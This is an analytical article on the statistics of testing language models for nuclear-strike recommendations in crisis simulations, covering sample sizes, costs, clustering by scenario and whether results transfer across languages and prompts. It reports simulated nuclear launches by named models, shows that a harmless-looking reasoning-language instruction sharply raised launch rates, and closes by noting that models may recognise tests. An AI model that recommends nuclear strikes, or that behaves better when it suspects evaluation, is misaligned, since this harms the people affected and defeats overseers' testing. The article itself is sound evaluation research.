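Each model gave 29,580 answers on NDM Bench, 376 fewer than a test for a rate of 1 in 10,000 would need if the answers were independent. They are not independent, which raises the number needed, along with every other number in this table and in those below.

### The risk of failing a good model

A test can accept a bad system or reject a good one. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use the standard industrial terms, calling the chance of the first error the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. The formula above fixes the consumer's risk at 5% for a model exactly at the target. It does not limit the producer's risk, which can be very large.

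If the target is 0.1% and the plan allows no nuclear choices in 2,995 runs, a model whose true rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of passing. A model whose true rate is a tenth of the target has a 74% chance, so about one in four such models fails despite being well below the target.

Allowing a few nuclear choices makes a model whose true rate is below the target more likely to pass, but the test needs more runs. With a one-sided 95% bound, the number of runs needed is 3.0, 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8 divided by the target rate when the test allows zero, one, two or three nuclear choices, respectively. The table uses a target of 0.1%, and in every row a model exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing.

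| Nuclear choices allowed | Runs | Pass chance at half the target | At a fifth | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 93% | 99% |

The plan in the second row looks like the best tradeoff. It requires 58% more runs than the first, but it cuts the chance of failing a model whose true rate is a tenth of the target from 26% to 8%. Models with rates close to the target remain hard to approve. To give a model at half the target rate an 80% chance of passing, the plan would have to allow 12 nuclear choices in about 19,450 runs.

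Accepting a target of 0.1% means accepting roughly one nuclear choice per 1,000 answers, so a model can meet the target even if it recommended a nuclear strike three times during its safety test. Some people will balk at approving such a model. If a single nuclear choice is disqualifying, the target is too lax and should be lowered.

### What the runs cost

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in autumn 2026. Runs submitted in batches, which don't return answers immediately, cost half as much. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

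The cost per run depends mostly on how much the model writes. The estimates below rest on three assumed cases:

- A short answer has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500. In a batch it costs $0.007.
- An answer with long reasoning has the same prompt and 5,000 tokens of output. In a batch it costs $0.052.
- A long game has 20 turns and two players, both Opus 5.5. Each player starts with a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the history adds 1,000 per turn, and each player writes 1,000 per turn.

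In the long game, each player processes 230,000 input tokens because the program resends the whole history every turn. At standard prices, this costs $1.32 per player. Caching cuts the price of repeated text to a twentieth of the normal input price, which lowers the cost to about $0.55 per player, or $1.09 for the game.

| Target rate | Short answers | Long reasoning | Long games |
|---|---|---|---|
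| 1% | $2 | $16 | $330 |
| 0.1% | $21 | $156 | $3,300 |
| 0.01% | $210 | $1,560 | $33,000 |
| One in a million | $21,000 | $156,000 | $3.3 million |

These are the costs of a clean test at 95% confidence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest generally available model at twice the per-token price of Opus 5.5. Using a second model to label free-text moves adds to the cost.

Single answers are cheap enough that cost doesn't justify stopping at 30 runs. For long games, a target of 1 in 10,000 per game costs about as much as a car, and a target of one in a million is beyond most research budgets.

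### How a good plan goes wrong

The 5% consumer's risk applies to one test with one fixed stopping point. Suppose a team restarts the count whenever a nuclear choice appears and reports the first clean series of 2,995 runs. A model exactly at the target passes each attempt with a probability of 5%, so its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Each attempt with such a model takes only 950 runs on average, because it ends at the first nuclear choice or at run 2,995.

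Extending the test is a subtler version of the same mistake. A team that sees one nuclear choice might continue to 4,742 runs, where the table allows one event, and then to 6,294 or 7,752 if more appear. Each plan is valid if the team chooses it in advance. But switching between them gives a model whose true rate equals the target four chances to pass, which raises its total probability of passing from 5% to about 11%. With no limit on extensions, such a model would eventually pass.

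Testing many conditions also creates more chances for a bound to be wrong. Correcting for all 108 combinations that Touchent tested raised the bound after 30 clean runs from 9.5% to 22.6%. Keeping it at 9.5% after the correction would have taken 77 clean runs per combination, or 8,316 in total.

No such correction is needed if a model must pass in *every* condition, because a model that is too dangerous in one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing in that one. But the producer's risk grows with the number of conditions. If ten languages are tested separately with no nuclear choice allowed, a model whose rate is a tenth of the target in each would pass in all ten only about 5% of the time. A plan with many conditions therefore needs more runs in each, whichever claim it is meant to support.

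If the model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) changes, the count of runs starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue the same for repairs to safety-critical programs. A repair can introduce a new fault that may make the program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again. The Department of Defense likewise requires fresh certification after any change to procedures, equipment or software that could make nuclear weapons less safe.

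Touchent ran all the experiments on a single day, 1 March 2026, and warns that providers can update or re-route commercial models without notice. A test that lasts for months should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and repeat a few reference prompts throughout to detect drift.

Legitimate changes to a system can have the same effect as restarting the test. If a developer rewords the system prompt after every failure, and the rewording never changes the model's behavior, ten versions have the same 40% chance of producing a false pass. A developer who expects to test up to ten versions can divide the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by ten. For a target of 0.1%, each version then needs 5,296 clean runs instead of 2,995.

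### Plans that can stop early

A team can look at the results after every run if it uses a valid method. The simplest method applies when the plan allows no nuclear choices. The team can then stop at the first one, because the model has already failed. Stopping early to pass a model takes more care.

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War for inspecting manufactured goods. The tester names two rates, the target and a lower rate that a good model should have. After each run, the tester computes

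L = (probability of the results at the target rate) / (probability of the results at the good rate)

With a target of 0.1% and a good rate of 0.01%, each nuclear choice multiplies *L* by 10, and each clean run lowers it by about 0.09%. Suppose a model passes when *L* falls to 1/20 and fails when *L* reaches 10. Then a model whose rate is at or above the target has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, and one whose rate is at or below the good rate has at most a 10% chance of ever failing.

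Under this plan, a model passes after 3,327 runs with no nuclear choices, after 5,885 with one, and after 8,443 with two. It fails if its second nuclear choice comes within the first 2,559 runs, or its third within the first 5,117. A nuclear choice on the first run also fails it, an artefact of the round numbers. About 72% of models at the good rate would pass at run 3,327. A model with a true rate of 1% would reach its second nuclear choice after 200 runs on average, and the test would end there.

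If no run produces a nuclear choice, Wald's test needs 332 more runs than the fixed plan of 2,995. The extra runs seem worthwhile because the test's rules allow the team to continue after a nuclear choice.

Confidence sequences are more flexible still. An ordinary 95% bound is valid at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a bound after every run, and all of these bounds hold together with 95% probability, so the team can stop whenever it likes, for any reason. One standard construction compares the probability of the results at each possible rate with their average probability over all rates from 0 to 1. If there have been no nuclear choices, the bound after *n* runs is the rate at which

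(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05/(n + 1)

This is the usual formula with 0.05 divided by n + 1. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.99%, compared with 0.30% for a test of fixed length. Getting below 0.1% takes about 12,400 clean runs, roughly four times as many as a fixed-length test. Giving low rates more weight in the average reduces that number, to about 8,100 with the Jeffreys prior, but the weighting has to be chosen before the first run. Confidence sequences suit a public benchmark that keeps adding runs without a set target. For a pass-or-fail decision, Wald's test needs far fewer runs.

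### Rates too low for testing alone

Engineers faced tiny target rates long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such a number comes from considering the risk across a whole fleet. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The same reasoning applies to the ministry's 10,000 consultations.

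They then ask what a failure-free test can show. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program survives another *t* hours after running for t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

Without a strong prior, a system that has passed a test with no failures has even odds of surviving another period of the same length. Even odds of another billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. A strong prior could make up for a shorter test, but a tester who can run only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must more or less believe, before testing, that the system will last that long.

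Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could justify such a belief. Even if a developer's ten earlier products all met the requirement, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one only an 11/12 probability of meeting it. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought combining several kinds of evidence helps somewhat but leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude.

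Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in the same year using classical statistics. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Their paper also contains an exception that fits language models rather well. The required test time depends on how often the system receives an input in service and how quickly a tester can simulate one. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. For a flight computer, which handles about ten inputs per second, the expected testing time to the first failure is 1.14 million years. For a system that receives one input a month, it is 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because they were studying real-time systems, and such slow systems are not usually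 real-time.

A model that advises on nuclear crises is slow in this sense. It might answer 10,000 questions while it is in use, but a tester can put thousands of simulated questions to it in parallel. If an answer takes 30 seconds and 1,000 run at a time, 3 million runs take about a day. The claim that testing is infeasible is therefore wrong for a target of one in a million, at least for single answers, but it is still reasonable for one in a billion. Three billion short answers would cost $21 million and take almost three years at the same speed, and the model would be obsolete by then.

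Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that other writers had attributed to them. The lowest rate that can be claimed depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. But as the statistical uncertainty shrinks, other doubts dominate, such as whether the test software works and whether it classifies the outputs correctly.

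More clean runs soon stop helping if the counting program might be broken. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the program cannot register a nuclear choice at all, and a 50% chance that the model's rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than practically zero. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, a working counter would almost certainly have recorded a nuclear choice within 3 million runs, but a broken one would show zero at either rate. After 3 million clean runs, the probability of the higher rate is therefore still about 1%, and another 3 million would barely change it. Spending an afternoon checking the counter would help more. Extra runs also don't make the simulated crises any more like real ones.

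Combining several safeguards is another way to reach very low rates. US nuclear weapons rely on this approach, since nobody could demonstrate a rate of one in a billion by testing warheads. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes switches called stronglinks, which open only on a unique signal pattern that lightning or static electricity is extremely unlikely to imitate. Each weapon typically has two, with different patterns. Other components, called weaklinks, are designed to fail early in a fire or crash and leave the weapon inoperable.

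The equivalent for language models would be a vote. If three models each recommend nuclear use in 1 of 1,000 answers, and their errors are independent, at least two will recommend it together in about 3 of a million votes. The weak point is the assumption of independence, which Butler and Finelli find reasonable for physical faults in electrically isolated hardware but not for design errors in software. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Models trained on much of the same text could easily have the same problem. To show that they don't, we would have to count their joint failures, which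 takes as many runs as testing a single model to the same target.

Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion is to design the wider system so that the software doesn't need an extremely low failure rate. They mention British guidance for nuclear power stations, under which safety assessments could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk.

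For an advisory model, the separate mechanism is presumably human review. If testing supports a rate of 1 in 10,000 for the model, reviewers must stop 99% of its nuclear recommendations to bring the overall rate down to one in a million. To support that 99% figure by the same formula, reviewers would have to stop 299 out of 299 recommendations in a test, and those recommendations would have to be as persuasive as the model's own.

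## Correcting for runs that share a scenario

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in 29,580 answers on NDM Bench, but those answers came from only 76 scenarios. How much this weakens the evidence depends on what the bound describes.

| What the bound describes | What counts as one trial | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over the tested prompts | An answer | 29,580 | 0.010% |
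| A single tested prompt | An answer to that prompt | 5 | 45% |
| The average over new scenarios of the same kind | A scenario | 76 | 3.9% |

All three bounds come from the formula for a count of zero, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

### The average over the tested prompts

Claude's rate probably differs from prompt to prompt, while the formula assumes a single rate. The bound survives this. Let the rates on the K = 5,916 prompts be p₁, p₂ and so on, with an average of p̄. Once the prompts are fixed, each answer is a separate random draw, so the probability that all five answers to every prompt are clean is

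[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)]⁵

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the geometric mean of a set of non-negative numbers (the *K*th root of their product) is never larger than their ordinary average. Here the numbers are the K factors in the brackets, and their ordinary average is 1 − p̄:

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)]^(1/K) ≤ 1 − p̄

Raising both sides to the power 5K, which equals *n*, gives

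P(no nuclear choices) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

Unequal rates therefore make a count of zero less likely than equal rates with the same average. If two prompts are asked once each, rates of 10% and 10% give an 81% chance of no nuclear choice, and rates of 0% and 20% give 80%. If Claude's average rate were above 0.010%, the right-hand side would be below 5%, and the true probability would be even lower.

The bound holds even though answers to the same scenario are similar, because the similarity comes from prompts having similar rates of nuclear choices, and the proof allows any rates. The bound would fail only if the draws themselves depended on each other, for example if a provider returned a stored answer instead of generating a new one.

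The 0.010% bound weights every prompt equally, but Jensen and colleagues weight every scenario equally, which gives more influence to answers from small scenarios. A scenario with no adversary has at most 9 acting states × 3 versions × 5 runs = 135 answers, while the average scenario has 389. If the smallest scenarios have 135 answers, the bound for their average is about 0.03%, because all the risk could lie in one of those scenarios.

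### A single tested prompt

Five answers without nuclear use are only weak evidence that a prompt rarely leads to it. If Claude chose nuclear use 45% of the time on a prompt, about one in 20 sets of five answers would still contain no nuclear use.

This 45% bound also applies to the prompt with the highest rate among the 5,916, without a correction for selecting it, because no prompt produced a nuclear choice. But few prompts can have rates that high. If two prompts both had rates above 26%, or ten prompts all had rates above 5.8%, the test would probably have produced at least one nuclear choice.

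The single-prompt bound matters if an organisation plans to use one fixed prompt repeatedly. It would have to run that exact prompt 299 times without a nuclear choice to get the bound below 1%.

### New scenarios of the same kind

A real crisis will not match any of the 76 scenarios exactly. To generalize to new scenarios, we have to treat the 76 as a random sample from all the scenarios the same experts might have written under the same guidelines.

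In the worst case, 3.9% of those possible scenarios always lead Claude to choose nuclear use, whatever the countries and the wording, and the others never do. A random sample of 76 scenarios then has a 5% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, no matter how many times Claude answers each scenario.

The bound is at most 3.9%, however the rates vary. The probability that a scenario produces no nuclear choices is at most one minus its average rate, so the probability that all 76 scenarios produce none is at most (1 − p̄)⁷⁶, where p̄ is the average rate across scenarios.

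The bound is much lower if the dangerous scenarios are only mildly dangerous. Suppose they lead to nuclear use in 1% of answers. A tested scenario like this would have a 98% chance of producing at least one nuclear choice in 389 answers. Up to 3.9% of new scenarios could still be like this, but the average rate of nuclear choices would be at most 0.04%.

Extreme differences between scenarios do occur, however. Without the losing scenario, Touchent's English runs would have shown no launches by Claude Opus 4.6.

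Treating the 76 scenarios as a random sample is also generous. Two experts who had trained together wrote them all, drawing on the same academic literature, so the scenarios may contain fewer than 76 distinct ideas. Studies with fewer scenarios give much weaker bounds. In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 made no nuclear choices in 30 games, but those games used only three starting situations. The upper bound on its rate of nuclear choices is 9.5% for those three situations and 63% for new ones.

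*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a principle from Abadie and colleagues that the need for a correction depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the conditions, not merely on whether answers within a group are correlated. In NDM Bench, for example, Claude's rate of nuclear threats runs from 7% when it advises Israel to 16% when it advises Pakistan, so answers for the same country are correlated. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the benchmark includes all of them, so a claim about advice to those states needs no correction for sampling countries. The scenarios are a sample, however, so a claim about crises in general must be corrected for that sampling.

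### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The bounds of 0.010% and 3.9% are the two ends of a range. Where the bound for new scenarios lies between them depends on how much the rate varies from one scenario to the next. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ:

ρ = (variance of the scenarios' rates) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

ρ is also the correlation between two answers drawn from the same scenario. It is 0 if every scenario has the same rate, and 1 if the model always chooses nuclear use in some scenarios and never in the rest.

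Suppose a scenario supplies *m* answers, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum is mσ² if they are independent. Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different answers, so the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The survey statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would provide as much information. With 389 answers per scenario and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 40, so Claude's 29,580 answers provide as much information as about 740 independent ones.

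| ρ | Design effect | Effective runs | 95% bound | Bound if the rates follow a Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29,580 | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 6,060 | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 740 | 0.4% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 195 | 150 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 389 | 76 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Even a ρ of 0.01 makes the bound five times as high, because each answer shares its scenario with 388 others. The table also assumes scenarios of equal size, but their sizes differ, which lowers the effective number of runs somewhat.

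The last column uses the model that Bowyer and colleagues propose for related questions. Each scenario has its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters *d*θ and *d*(1 − θ), where θ is the average rate. The answers follow a binomial distribution at that scenario's rate. A large *d* keeps the rates close together, and ρ equals 1/(1 + *d*).

The two columns differ because the same ρ can describe different patterns of rates across scenarios. The design effect approximates the least favourable pattern, in which a few scenarios have a rate of about ρ and the rest have a rate of zero. At ρ = 0.5, 3.9% of scenarios could have a 50% rate, for an average of 2%. A Beta distribution also includes many scenarios with small but noticeable rates, and 389 answers per scenario would probably have revealed some of those. We can't tell from clean data which pattern is right, so the design effect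 is the safer choice.

### Why ρ has to come from somewhere else

When no answer includes a nuclear choice, the scenarios' observed rates are all zero, and so is their variance. The formula for ρ then becomes zero divided by zero, and the usual corrections fail for the same reason.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. For each scenario, the researcher adds up how far its answers lie above or below the overall average, then squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of answers:

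SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over scenarios of (sum of deviations in the scenario)² )

Deviations mostly cancel if the answers in a scenario are unrelated, but if the answers all deviate in the same direction, the deviations add up and the standard error grows. Miller describes the result as a "sliding scale" between treating every answer as independent and treating each scenario as a single observation. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations of language models, includes this method.

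This correction works well for models with many nuclear choices. GLM-4.7 chose nuclear use in 0.98% of its answers, with a margin of about ±0.11 percentage points if the answers are independent. If ρ is 0.1, the margin grows to ±0.7 points. The correction doesn't work for Claude, because every deviation is zero and the standard error is therefore zero too.

Jensen and colleagues compute their intervals by bootstrapping whole scenarios, which accounts for the clustering but still gives Claude an interval of zero width. A random-intercept model gives each cluster its own shift up or down from the average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a model recovers the same within-cluster covariance as Miller's formula if all clusters are equally correlated. The model does no better for Claude, because the size of the shifts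 must be estimated from the data, and Claude's data contain no variation in nuclear use.

*GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. NDM Bench has 76 clusters, but meeting that minimum doesn't help when none of them contains an event.

### Borrowing ρ from nuclear threats

Claude did threaten nuclear use in about 10% of its answers, and those threats varied across prompts. All five of its answers were identical on 47% of escalation prompts. The figure for all eight models together is 43%, and Scale AI reports a range from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the least consistent model, to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent.

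Agreement of 43% is low for anyone who wants reliable advice, but it is far higher than independent answers would produce. If Claude had drawn every answer from its overall mix of choices, regardless of the prompt, only about 2% of prompts would have received five identical answers.

The prompts that mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers give a more direct estimate of ρ.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Prompts with a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Mix expected if ρ were 0 | Implied ρ between repeats |
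|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 17% | 40% | about 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 42% | 68% | about 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13% | 51% | about 0.7 |
| All eight models | 14.4% | 24% | 54% | not estimated |

The first two columns of figures come from Jensen and colleagues. The implied ρ is the value at which a Beta distribution of rates reproduces the observed share of mixed prompts. It is approximate, partly because the overall rates weight scenarios equally but the shares of mixed prompts don't.

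These values describe repeats of the *same* prompt. Two different prompts from one scenario can also differ in their countries and wording, so the correlation within a scenario should be no higher than these values, though it may still be large. Using an earlier version of the benchmark and seven models, Jensen and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a model's most common answer to a prompt was nuclear. Given one nuclear and one non-nuclear case, the program rated the nuclear case as more likely to be nuclear 90% of the time from the scenario and the added sentences alone, and 60% of the time from the countries alone.

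In the test of added sentences, mentioning an existential threat and a tactical strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threat or use from 12.8% to 15.5%. With 9,860 answers per version, the 95% interval for the increase is about 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points if the answers are treated as independent. Resampling scenarios gives an interval of 0.06 to 5.23 points, which is 2.7 times as wide and barely excludes zero. The increase was no longer significant after Jensen and colleagues corrected for their other comparisons.

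For Claude, then, a ρ of 0.5 is a reasonable cautious value, and it gives a bound of 2% for new scenarios. But nuclear use may be concentrated in fewer scenarios than nuclear threats, since it probably takes a more extreme situation. Nuclear use by other models would be a better source for estimating ρ. GLM-4.7 made nearly 290 such choices, and anyone with the released responses can count how many scenarios they came from. Still, borrowing ρ from other data gains little, because the 3.9% bound needs no assumption about ρ and is only twice as high. It therefore makes sense to report the 3.9% bound first.

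### GPT-5.2's rare nuclear choices

Jensen and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 made nuclear choices less than 0.01% of the time, but not how many it made or in which scenarios. Their response files on Harvard Dataverse should contain both, and these details would affect what we can expect in new scenarios.

If there was just one nuclear choice, it occurred in one of the 76 scenarios and can't show whether such choices cluster by scenario. The exact 95% bound on the share of new scenarios that would produce a nuclear choice in a test of this size is then 6.1%.

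If several nuclear choices all fell in one scenario, the 6.1% would stay the same, but something in that scenario would probably be making the model more likely to choose nuclear use. Two choices would land in the same scenario by chance only about once in 76 times, or slightly more often because the scenarios differ in size. The next step would be to run that scenario a few thousand more times and to write new scenarios that share its main features. If the choices were all answers to one prompt, that prompt could produce them at a high rate even though the overall share is tiny.

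If the nuclear choices fell in two different scenarios, the bound on the share of scenarios affected would rise to 8.1%. This result would still be more reassuring in one respect, because it fits a model with a very low rate in every scenario better than a model in which only a few scenarios trigger nuclear choices. When the rate is low and even across scenarios, the ordinary formula for independent answers is roughly right.

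### Splitting a budget between scenarios and repeats

Suppose a team does 3,000 runs and none produces a nuclear choice. The bound for new scenarios depends on how the team divided the runs among the scenarios it tested.

| Scenarios × runs per scenario | Bound if ρ = 0.1 | Bound if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 300 × 10 | 0.19% | 0.55% |
| 30 × 100 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 × 1,000 | 9.6% | 39% |

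If new scenarios cost nothing, every run should use a new one. The bound then no longer depends on ρ at all. In practice, a good scenario takes experts hours to write and review, while a short answer costs less than a cent. If a scenario costs *C* and a run costs *c*, the number of runs per scenario that gives the most effective runs for the money is

m = √( (C/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a scenario costs $500 and a short answer costs $0.007, the best number of runs per scenario is about 800 when ρ is 0.1 and 270 when ρ is 0.5. NDM Bench's average of 389 lies between the two. If each run is instead a long game costing $1.09, the best numbers are 64 and 21.

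At ρ = 0.5, cutting the short answers from 270 to 50 per scenario lowers the effective sample size by less than 2%, so the exact number matters little. Adding runs to the same scenarios can never raise the effective sample size above the number of scenarios divided by ρ. For NDM Bench with ρ = 0.1, that ceiling is 760, and the benchmark has already reached about 740. Nearly all further spending should therefore go into new scenarios.

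A language model could easily write thousands of scenarios, but a thousand variations on the same border dispute are closer to one scenario with a thousand prompts. The team would have to group scenarios with similar plots and treat each group as one unit.

Within a scenario, varying the countries and the wording is better than repeating a prompt exactly, because exact repeats are the most correlated. A few exact repeats are still useful, since measuring how much a model's answers vary by chance requires at least two answers to the same prompt. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question before computing a standard error, because treating them all as separate observations makes the sample look larger than it is. The ecologist Hurlbert named this mistake "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

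Repeating a prompt adds no information if the model always gives the same answer to it, as most models do nearly all the time at a temperature near zero. Five identical copies of 5,916 answers would count as 5,916 runs, not 29,580. Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a temperature of 1. Even at a temperature of zero, reshuffling the options would have made most of their repeats different prompts, but those repeats would mainly have tested the model's sensitivity to the order of the options.

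## Checking whether the bound carries over to other prompts and settings

When the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none of Touchent's 30 English runs, which puts an upper bound of 9.5% on its launch rate in English. It also launched in none of the 30 Japanese or 30 French runs, but it launched in 9 of the 30 Portuguese runs. If the Portuguese rate were 9.5%, nine or more launches would occur in about one in 700 sets of 30 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the Portuguese result.

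The three clean results were correct for the languages they came from. Pooling them gives 90 clean runs and a bound of 3.3%, which is even further below the rate seen in Portuguese. Treating each language as a single trial, as with scenarios, gives a bound of 63% on the average rate in new languages. The result in Portuguese, the fourth language, shows why such a wide bound is reasonable.

Suppose a test bounds the rate at *B* under the tested conditions, and a share *w* of real use falls outside them. The rate out there could be anything up to 100%, so all we can guarantee is

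overall rate ≤ (1 − w) · B + w

Claude Sonnet 4.5's bound on NDM Bench is 0.010%. If 1% of use falls outside the tested conditions, the overall bound is 1.01%, because the model could recommend a strike every time in that 1%. More runs of the same prompts cannot bring the bound below 1%. The model is unlikely to recommend a strike every time, but if it did so in 30% of the untested use, the overall rate would be 0.3%, thirty times the bound from the test.

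### Language and added instructions

The table shows some of Touchent's launch rates, each from about 30 runs.

| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
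| Claude Haiku 4.5, level | 33% | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

The Claude models were more restrained in Japanese than in English. Switching from English to French lowered Sonnet's rate from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning, but raised Gemini's from 53% to 100% in the same scenario. No single multiplier could convert an English rate into a rate for another language.

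Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so some of these differences may come from the particular translation rather than the language. This uncertainty matters for explaining the effect but much less for the bound, because anyone who uses a model in Portuguese also uses some particular Portuguese wording.

Touchent also tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning's language, using Sonnet in the scenario where Alpha is winning. An extra instruction told the model to write all its internal analysis in English or in Japanese. With an English prompt, the instruction to reason in English raised launches from 12 of 30 runs (40%) to 28 of 30 (93%), a difference with a p-value of about 0.00002 by Fisher's exact test. The launch rate was 37% with an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, 80% with a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, and 7% with Japanese for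 both. The language of the reasoning therefore had a larger effect than the language of the prompt.

The jump from 40% to 93% is the most worrying result for anyone relying on a bound. The added sentence mentions neither weapons nor winning, and it looks like a formatting request that an office might put in a system prompt without much thought. Touchent attributes the jump to the sentence pushing the model towards calculating the best strategy. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral vocabulary and in 11 of the other 17. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Touchent chose the keywords after reading the outputs, and the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

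A few added words can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and played ten games per condition. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write privately about de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none.

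Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their result for nuclear actions is too small to give that argument much support. Ten games without a nuclear action leave an upper bound of 26% per game. The six nuclear actions could have come from one or two games, but the difference would be statistically significant only if they came from at least five. And if a fifty-word prompt can make a model safer, another prompt of that length can presumably undo the effect, so the bound for a model with a protective prompt no longer applies once someone edits the prompt.

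Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, is another such setting. Touchent set it to low for the models that allow a choice, so those rates may not hold when the models reason for longer.

### The state being advised and the objective

Across the eight models on NDM Bench, the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use averages 10% when the model advises the United States, 19.9% for Pakistan and 31.1% for North Korea. Nuclear use alone stays below 2% for every model, so the differences between countries are mostly in threats. Every model chooses nuclear options most often for North Korea except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chooses them most often for France and Pakistan.

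These differences may reflect countries' nuclear policies, and Jensen and colleagues don't call them bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model with this information may reasonably give its leaders different advice. In a smaller check that allowed models to reject all the listed options, a quarter of the responses for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

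A ministry advises one state, so it needs a bound for that state rather than an average over nine. If the prompts divide about evenly, Claude gave roughly 3,300 answers per state. With no nuclear use in 3,300 answers, the bound over the tested prompts for that state is 0.09%, nine times the bound for the whole benchmark.

The added sentences about an existential threat and a possible strategic strike had smaller effects. They raised the combined rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

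League and Dawson changed the objective instead, and nuclear use occurred only when Red had orders to settle the border dispute on its own terms. In the two earlier versions of the game, both sides found ways out of the crisis, although the first included nuclear demonstrations.

League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs per version can't show why the results differ. With three runs per version, even a perfect split of 0 of 3 against 3 of 3 has a p-value of 0.10. With five runs per version, a perfect split would have a p-value of 0.008. Their game also uses free-text moves and sets no goals, unlike Payne's, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of either difference.

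They propose a better experiment that would keep the model version and scenario fixed and test every combination of move format (free text or menu) and goals (self-chosen or assigned). They expect it to take a few hundred runs. At the $1.09 estimated above for a long game with Claude Opus 5.5, 400 games would cost about $440, so it is a little surprising that the question is still open.

### When the model suspects a test

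*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Laine and colleagues that language models can recognise when a prompt looks like a test rather than real use. A count of zero nuclear choices is weaker evidence about how a model will behave in real use if the model classed the simulation as a likely test.

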